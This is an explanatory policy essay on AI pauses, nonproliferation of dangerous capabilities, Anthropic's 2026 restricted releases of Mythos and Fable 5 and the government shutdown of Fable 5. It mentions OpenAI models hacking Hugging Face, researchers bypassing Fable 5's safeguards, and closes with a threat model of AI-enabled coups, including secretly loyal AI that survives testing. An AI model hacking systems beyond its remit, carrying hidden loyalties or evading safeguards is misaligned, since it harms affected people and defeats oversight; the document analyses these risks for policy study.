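Many supporters accept that a pause would have no fixed length. They say it should end when the world agrees it is safe to continue, or decides to take the risk anyway. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* proposes agreeing in advance on "red lines" that would start a pause and "green lines" that would begin to end it. Kokotajlo also wants to build superintelligence eventually. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. Agreeing on conditions in advance would reduce the danger Barnett describes, if someone could write conditions that an AI might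 meet.

The main prohibition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is permanent from the start. But a later Congress could repeal it, and it wouldn't bind other countries. To cause the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, a ban would have to last almost everywhere, through many changes of government.

### How else a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. They include the dangers that Belrose and Barnett describe, and several that can now be partly checked against events since 2023.

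One danger is that a pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause again. This would have been a serious objection to the 2023 letter. A six-month pause would have ended that autumn, long before the incidents that Sanders and Casar now cite, and many people also thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big models. The objection is weaker in 2026. Another danger is that people ignore the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility. Companies did ignore the 2023 letter, but calls for a pause have since become more common and more ambitious.

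A pause could also cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another. One pause supporter replied that the economy managed without superintelligence before and that existing AI would keep running. This is true, but much current investment depends on expectations of better AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that its treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

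The same supporter dismissed several of the dangers, such as secret projects and cheating, arguing that they describe a failed pause and that a failed pause is no reason to go faster. But a failed pause could be worse than no pause. For example, a ban that exempted the government's own laboratories might push AI research into secret military programmes. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no military exemption, but it doesn't specify whether "person or entity" includes federal agencies.

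Bostrom thinks the risks depend on who imposes the pause. He is least worried about a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. After OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Altman confirmed that OpenAI had paused training on them. But leads are now only a few months long, so companies can pause only briefly unless they slow down together. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer, but it is more likely to produce bureaucracy, military projects or a permanent ban. An international prohibition with good inspections would reduce the danger of secret military work but make a permanent ban even more likely. Bostrom also suggests that America and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the data centres were idle.

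Other critics of a pause prefer requirements for transparency and outside audits, followed by narrower laws for any remaining danger. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what should happen if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous. The same question arises in one version of Bostrom's model, in which developers test an AI repeatedly and launch it sooner if it passes. The tests are fairly weak, and a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. They still improve the expected outcome, but only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

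## The strategy of keeping dangerous AI out of wide circulation

A government that doesn't want to stop AI development can still try to control who gets the results. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for doing so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

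Hendrycks and colleagues expect America and China to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them lasting dominance. They consider terrorist groups and small pariah states less predictable, so they want the great powers to keep dangerous AI away from them, as those powers have long tried to do with fissile material. They reject an American race to reach superintelligence first, partly because China would not wait for it to succeed. Under their plan, several states would still have advanced AI, so permanent rule by a single group is less likely than under a monopoly. But a few governments and companies would still decide what everyone else may use.

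### Chips, weights and safeguards

In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could guide a similar group through designing a lethal virus, which unlike a gas would multiply, and through finding the materials and working out how to spread it. They reported in 2025 that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Their other main fear is an attack on infrastructure. For example, hackers could cause power surges by switching large numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes. The surges could burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

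The strategy would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, even if criminals could also use it. It would restrict technologies that favour attackers and could do harm on a vast scale. Whether to restrict those that favour attackers but do only local harm is treated as debatable. The strategy would restrict AI that can help make weapons of mass destruction by controlling chips, weights and the use of finished models.

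Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. The goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would oversee the scrapping of old ones. Changes to firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could let a chip determine its country by timing signals from several known places, and shut down if it had crossed a border without permission.

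Information security would protect model weights and research ideas. Companies would vet their staff, give few of them access to the weights, and watch for insiders who might publish a model out of conviction. They would have to keep out well-funded terrorists but not the Chinese state, because defending against China could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any AI as good as an expert virologist.

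Safeguards apply to the models that the public can use. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing involves weapons. Identity checks would let virologists bypass these safeguards, and governments would test them. But Hendrycks and colleagues would rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than license them, because good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up.

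### Why a fixed capability gets harder to contain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the world must therefore keep such AI away from most people indefinitely. She thinks a serious attempt to do so would fail and damage freedom.

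Her argument depends on the difference between a frontier target, which covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time, and a fixed-capability target, which covers every model that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Frontier models have become more expensive to train, so few organisations can build them, but any given capability gets cheaper because researchers find more efficient methods and chips improve. A terrorist only needs an AI good enough for the attack, so a policy against misuse has to contain a fixed capability.

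How fast the cost falls is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability shrinks about sixfold a year. The paper places 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. This allows comparisons between models released years apart that never took the same test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier estimate of a twofold to sixfold reduction a year. The table shows how these rates, and a threefold rate between them, would reduce the cost of training a capability that costs $100 million today if the price of computing stayed the same.

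| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million | $3.1 million |
| Threefold | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | $410,000 |
| Sixfold | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 | $13,000 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a yearly gain of about 1.3 times in the computing a dollar buys. At that rate, the $460,000 in the table would fall to about $210,000 in three years. A large company can afford $100 million, but so many organisations can afford $210,000 that nobody could inspect them all.

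The same arithmetic applies to a legal threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ calculations to train, and a government monitors every training run of at least that size. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the capability takes fewer than 5 × 10²³ calculations three years later, so the government has to lower its threshold more than two-hundredfold to keep catching it. If the government only wanted to monitor the largest training runs, it could raise the threshold instead. Those runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that rate they would reach about 10²⁸ calculations over the same period. The government could then keep monitoring only a handful of companies.

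Hendrycks and colleagues defend chip controls by pointing to a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to think a group with few chips won't build the best model of its day. But such a group may still be able to build last year's best model, or the one from three years ago, so the correlation doesn't address Toner's argument.

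The table's estimates could be too high or too low. An efficient method helps a terrorist group only if the group learns about it, so companies that keep their methods secret slow the fall in cost for outsiders. Ho and colleagues also treat capability as a single number, although they found that some companies' models were unexpectedly strong at coding and others at interpreting images, so the cost of an AI virologist might fall faster or slower than the average. Training costs stop mattering once somebody publishes or steals the weights, because anyone with a copy pays only to run the model.

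Toner asks readers to imagine that atomic bombs needed less uranium every year. At first, governments could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would face the same difficulty, but these controls would face it sooner, because the capabilities that worry Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to what AI can already do.

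### Adaptation buffers

Opponents of AI controls often show that containment would be draconian and wouldn't work, and stop there. Toner objects that this leaves the original danger in place. She proposes instead using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

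Governments could defend against cyberattacks by helping critical infrastructure companies rework their security, getting the newest models' capabilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and paying for vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner presents these ideas as sketches and says she isn't an expert in either field. Most of them don't depend on using AI, and the biological measures, apart from DNA screening, would also help in a natural pandemic.

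In an example with invented numbers, a frontier model gains a dangerous skill in January, and free models with the same skill appear 12 months later. Hospitals and water companies start preparing in January and need 30 months, so they are exposed for 18 months. If forecasters see the skill coming six months early and preparations begin then, the exposure falls to 12 months. If developers also delay the free models by six months, the exposure falls to six months. Toner recommends both forecasting and delay. She values tests of how much AI helps novices make biological weapons for their early warning, and she supports keeping new frontier models private for a while.

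She thus objects mainly to making nonproliferation last. Her objection also doesn't apply to controls that target frontier AI. Export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many organisations assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips used to train a frontier model. She thinks chips that report their location would do little against terrorists but might help America and China check each other's compliance with an agreement about advanced AI.

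Toner also makes an exception for loss of control. People have often had to adapt to powerful new tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against such machines.

She also doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough to prevent a catastrophic misuse of AI. A new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several dangers arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she is pessimistic about the world's chances of coping.

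Toner has noticed that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something close to her own position. They would delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time. They are at least as worried about an AI takeover as about terrorists, but she suspects that they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. If she's right, their reticence does harm. A two-year delay needs far less state power than permanent containment, so advocates who ask for permanent containment when they only want a delay make their policy look more oppressive than it is, and they might get permanent containment.

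### How restriction could raise the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University go further than Toner. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that nonproliferation would be infeasible and that pursuing it could make AI more dangerous. They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

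One danger of restricting AI is monoculture. If only a few models remain, thousands of products will depend on each one, and a flaw in a model will expose every product built on it, just as worms could spread through huge numbers of similar Windows computers in the 2000s. Fewer people could also look for such flaws, because only researchers at the companies that own the models would have the deep access that safety research requires.

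Narayanan and Kapoor also think that controls on models divert attention from defences that work better. For example, an attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same requests, so a safeguard strict enough to stop the attacker would also stop the marketers. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, a model too restricted to find flaws in software would be useless to the people who repair them, while determined attackers could train their own.

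*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime. This practical objection resembles the argument about the climber and the chalk, in which protection makes the eventual fall worse.

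Whether restriction backfires in this way depends on how defenders respond. Suppose it keeps a capability from attackers for an extra 12 months. If hospitals and utilities go on preparing at the same speed, they are exposed for 12 months less. If governments relax and preparations slip by 18 months, hospitals and utilities are exposed for six months longer than they would have been without the restriction. Neither essay measures that slippage. Preparations could even speed up, since the announcement that a model is too dangerous to release may alarm people into action, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early use of a restricted model.

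The concern about liberty seems better founded. Kapoor and Narayanan consider today's export controls on chips fairly modest. But open-weight models and paid access to closed ones put the public at most a few months behind the frontier, so a government trying to contain a capability would have to restrict both. It would need lasting authority over which models companies may release, and it might soon be deciding what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of containment to say where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers may travel.

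The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" rules. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a rule more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such a rule can be justified, but they want better reasons for it than for an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals differ a good deal by this standard. Making developers liable for disasters would go through legislatures and courts. A ban on publishing certain weights would restrict many harmless users to stop a few dangerous ones, even if every country agreed to it by treaty.

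In November 2026 the two founded STABL, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, which brings them closer to Toner's view. But wide availability depends partly on policy. A government ban on the most capable open-weight models could make the forecast wrong, at least for a while, so the forecast alone doesn't show that a ban would be futile.

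### Encryption, bug-hunting and uranium

Each side supports its case with history. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once tried to keep strong encryption from spreading, because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It controlled exports, proposed giving the authorities a back door into every system, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

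The episode shows how hard it is to contain something short enough to print on a T-shirt, and how badly a government can misjudge a technology's value. But encryption mainly protects people, so Hendrycks and colleagues' test would have let it spread, while an AI that could design a virus might fail that test. The outcome also weakens the fear that government powers like these only ever grow, since in this case they shrank. Kapoor and Narayanan also give an example of such powers growing. After the invention of dynamite, a wave of terrorism helped to expand the FBI's surveillance, and Americans accepted it.

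Their other precedent, which is closer to AI, is fuzzing. For years programmers have used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale that no human can match. Anyone can download a fuzzer, including attackers, but defenders knew their own systems better and had fuller access to them, so fuzzing became a standard way of making software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already adapted to one jump to superhuman bug-finding without extraordinary laws.

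They admit that such transitions can be rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. The precedent also depends on defenders being able to repair the flaws they find. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, while the software that runs a power station may go unrepaired for years or decades because the plant can't stop or the supplier has gone out of business. A tool that finds flaws in both would help Chrome's defenders and the power station's attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this argument, since they list power grids and hospitals among the places in real danger.

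Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, but that nuclear weapons appear to be the most popular comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium because both are physical, hard to make and countable. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the methods for building it are well known and rivals can match the most advanced systems within months.

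The uranium comparison fits training better than it fits use. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which come from few suppliers. But a trained model is a file. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of an essay in Foreign Affairs, points out that officials can track and account for bomb materials, whereas people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. Gibbons quotes another argument from Foreign Affairs, that nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing a transformative capability for general use.

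Even the nuclear regime may have been less successful than those who want to copy it suppose. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* counts five recognised nuclear states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified and four more countries that have acquired the bomb since, though historians generally think that one of the four, Israel, already had it. The article attributes the slow spread mostly to American power, because allies that trusted the United States to defend them saw no need for their own weapons. If that is right, an AI treaty would need to offer countries something similar in return for restraint. An offer of protection would not give terrorist groups a reason to hold back.

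Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful in one way, as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few companies decide whether to release AI that could eventually harm millions. Nonproliferation would protect the public from strangers with dangerous models, but make it more dependent on those executives and the officials who supervise them.

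### When defences come too late

The case for restriction is strongest for attacks that society can't tolerate even once, or can't learn to withstand at an acceptable cost. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a new virus could spread widely before anyone developed a treatment, and many existing viruses still have no cure. They add that spending more doesn't always produce a defence. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, but never built one that worked.

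People still have defences without a cure. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker with good instructions must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can obstruct each of those steps. Masks and clean air also work against new viruses. But screening that catches 95% of dangerous orders, which would be excellent against ordinary crime, is much less reassuring if a single missed order could start a pandemic.

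Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability can be worthwhile even if it only postpones the danger. Suppose that making a capability widely available brings a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Keeping it restricted for one more year then saves 10,000 lives on average, and three more months saves 2,500. These benefits have to be weighed against the drawbacks of delay, such as missing out on drugs that outside researchers would have discovered in that time, and against any slippage in preparing defences. But critics who say that nonproliferation gains "only" a few months have not shown that it is useless.

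Governments can pursue both delay and resilience. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes this combination for America. Its authors, who include Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want the country to develop technologies that help society withstand AI-driven shocks, and to extend its lead over China so that it has more time to manage the risks. They also rule out measures that would create a regulator likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Combining the two approaches still means dividing money and attention between them, but the policy doesn't depend on either one working perfectly.

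Defenders of restriction can also doubt that anyone will build this resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that governments had long been accused of investing far too little in protection against dangers such as pandemics, and in 2026 they found the American government's efforts underwhelming. Resilience requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to change how they work, whereas a president can order a handful of companies to withhold a model. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that restrictions are also morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

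Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, likewise urges policymakers to make resilience the central goal of AI policy. This is good advice, but a vaccine stockpile can't protect anyone if Congress hasn't funded it. If dangerous models are a few months from general release and the defences are years away, a restriction may be the only protection available in time. Any such restriction should come with a budget and a schedule for the defences, because otherwise the government will face the same choice again when the restriction expires.

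### Where the two sides agree

In practice the two sides have much in common. Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan all see value in screening orders for synthetic DNA and in testing what frontier models can do. None of them thinks a technical safeguard inside a model is enough by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan say people on both sides also support transparency rules, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, though the two had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these measures. They concede that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that good evaluations before release could give defenders more time.

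The disagreement over misuse is therefore mostly about how long a restriction should last and how far a government should go to enforce it. Hendrycks and colleagues want a lasting barrier against terrorists. Toner would accept a short one, and the Princeton researchers would accept some short delays but oppose the powers needed for longer ones. The critics' case gets stronger as costs fall, but the case for restriction is stronger in the first few months or year or two, while a capability is still expensive and the defences are unfinished.

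They disagree more deeply about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative, and they expect the defences that protect a power grid from human hackers to protect it from AI as well. But they acknowledge that some measures they favour, including open model releases and greater competition, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Open releases are harder to reverse than subsidies or competition law, because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

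## Restricted release of the strongest models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public, and gave it first to selected companies so they could repair their software. This was close to how Toner recommends using an adaptation buffer. In June Anthropic released a similar model to everyone, with safeguards. Three days later the American government ordered the company to cut off foreign users.

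### A head start for selected defenders

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its programming skill made it unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which use those flaws to break into systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers. It wanted the owners of important software to secure it first, and it wanted time to develop safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

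Eleven outside partners joined at the launch on 7 April, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, and promised a public report on the results within 90 days.

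Anthropic described three sets of flaws that maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, which let a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

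By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it. According to an account in Techdirt, dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in mid-May because Mythos was uncovering weaknesses at an unprecedented rate and the company was racing to fix them.

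### How large the jump was

A company that withholds a model also makes its own claims hard to check. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was able to test it. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps.

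The most thorough review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the trend had continued, frontier models would have caught up with Mythos Preview around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the whole interval.

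Most of those tests measure how well the model writes exploits. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was also paying for a lot of extra searching. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

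If the improvement was mainly in writing exploits, the restriction looks better than its critics allow. Anthropic was withholding an ability that attackers need more than defenders do, and defenders without access could still find many of the same flaws with older models. But they would have needed more staff time to separate real flaws from false alarms, and small organisations outside the programme were the least likely to have that time.

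### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, to vetted partners. It also released Claude Fable 5, which Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The original partners therefore had a nine-week head start, and the 150 newcomers had at most one week. But the public version came with safeguards against misuse for hacking, so attackers still lacked the access that partners had.

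According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had never promised that the safeguards were perfect, and it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

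On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing.

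Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department used its export powers to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both models for everybody.

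The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that it had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the ability was not unusual. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government never publicly disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew something that would have justified the shutdown.

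Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the department told Anthropic on 26 June that it would relax the controls on Mythos. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, which left other developers to guess what the government would expect of them.

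Also on 26 June, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI announced that at the government's request it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", and warns that such restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

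### A licensing system without a licensing law

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had argued this at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No law requires companies to get official approval before selling an AI model, but the administration had in effect decided what standards a new model must meet, who could have it early and when the company could release it to everyone else. Companies could refuse a "voluntary" request, but they had all seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight.

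The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of Trump, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created a mandatory approval system, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The evidence for coercion is stronger in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's, because OpenAI agreed to the request and outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused.

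The legal basis is also weak. American export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but it isn't obvious that letting someone chat with a model releases any technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unlikely that officials could instead have put the models on the list of controlled items, because the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025.

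The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and then declined to publish it. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but doesn't think it requires this much secrecy. For decades the government has published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

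Secrecy makes abuse easier to hide. The Center for American Progress describes an administration that gives one party's national committee a new model before an election but withholds it from the other's, or one that holds back a company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute, and the company was challenging the label in court when the Commerce Department issued the export order. The think tank concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published criteria, it would be hard to tell a justified order from a vindictive one.

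### The defenders left outside

Any selective release leaves some defenders without the model. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported soon afterwards that German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts about the danger. The shutdown in June left many more people without the model. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, describes a letter from more than 30 professionals who wanted it back, partly because they needed it to repair weaknesses in their networks.

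Vice President JD Vance made the complaint most bluntly, on the All-In podcast in September. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told AI companies, as quoted by Townhall. He said that Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool while companies "desperate" for defences against it were "being denied access". He also objected that the people who had built the danger were asking for worldwide regulation when they should have been giving out defences.

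Vance is right that a developer which creates a new danger owes something to the people it endangers. But his remedy depends on the defensive tool being separate from the hacking tool, and they are mostly the same model. A developer can add safeguards meant to allow a bank's request and block a thief's, which was the purpose of Fable 5. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the jailbreak that alarmed the government in June was a request to find and fix flaws, which is the use Vance wanted more companies to have. His own administration also caused some of the exclusion, because the July agreement limited Mythos 5 to organisations the government had approved.

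The better answer to the complaint is to admit more defenders sooner. On 6 October, six months after the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic opened three tiers of access through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the general trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level only a month later, leaving newcomers little time to use their advantage.

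### When exclusive access could become permanent power

Being left out of Project Glasswing was a disadvantage but hardly an existential threat. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how unequal access could become one. None of the three is an outside critic of the AI safety movement. Davidson, for example, works at Forethought, a research institute that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and discussed the paper on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

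The paper starts from the premise that seizing a country has always taken many people. A general needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that can do their jobs removes that obstacle. The paper describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The people who build AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves, and that loyalty would survive testing and take effect after an army had adopted the AI. Or a few people could have abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion that nobody else has.

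Exclusive access matters most for the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. If a company's AI became good enough to do the company's own research, its leaders could keep each new version internal and use it to help build the next, and a lead of a few months might grow into an enormous one. A handful of executives or officials could then run a huge number of copies with the safeguards switched off. They wouldn't need many employees, so few people could object or warn anyone. The copies could break into military systems, design new weapons and plan the takeover. Afterwards, AI could also do the work of keeping the group in power, which might make the takeover permanent, and so existential.

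The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives a guess of about 10% for the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, or roughly a third of a percentage point a year if the risk is spread evenly. That figure covers all three routes to a coup, so the risk from exclusive access alone must be smaller.

The paper recommends that developers forbid their AI from helping with a coup, enforce that rule even against their own senior staff, and have auditors look for secret loyalties. It also recommends that they share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that nobody has such abilities alone, but none of its safeguards require companies to publish their strongest models. For governments, it recommends setting rules for their own use of AI, supervising the leading developers, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one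 supplier.

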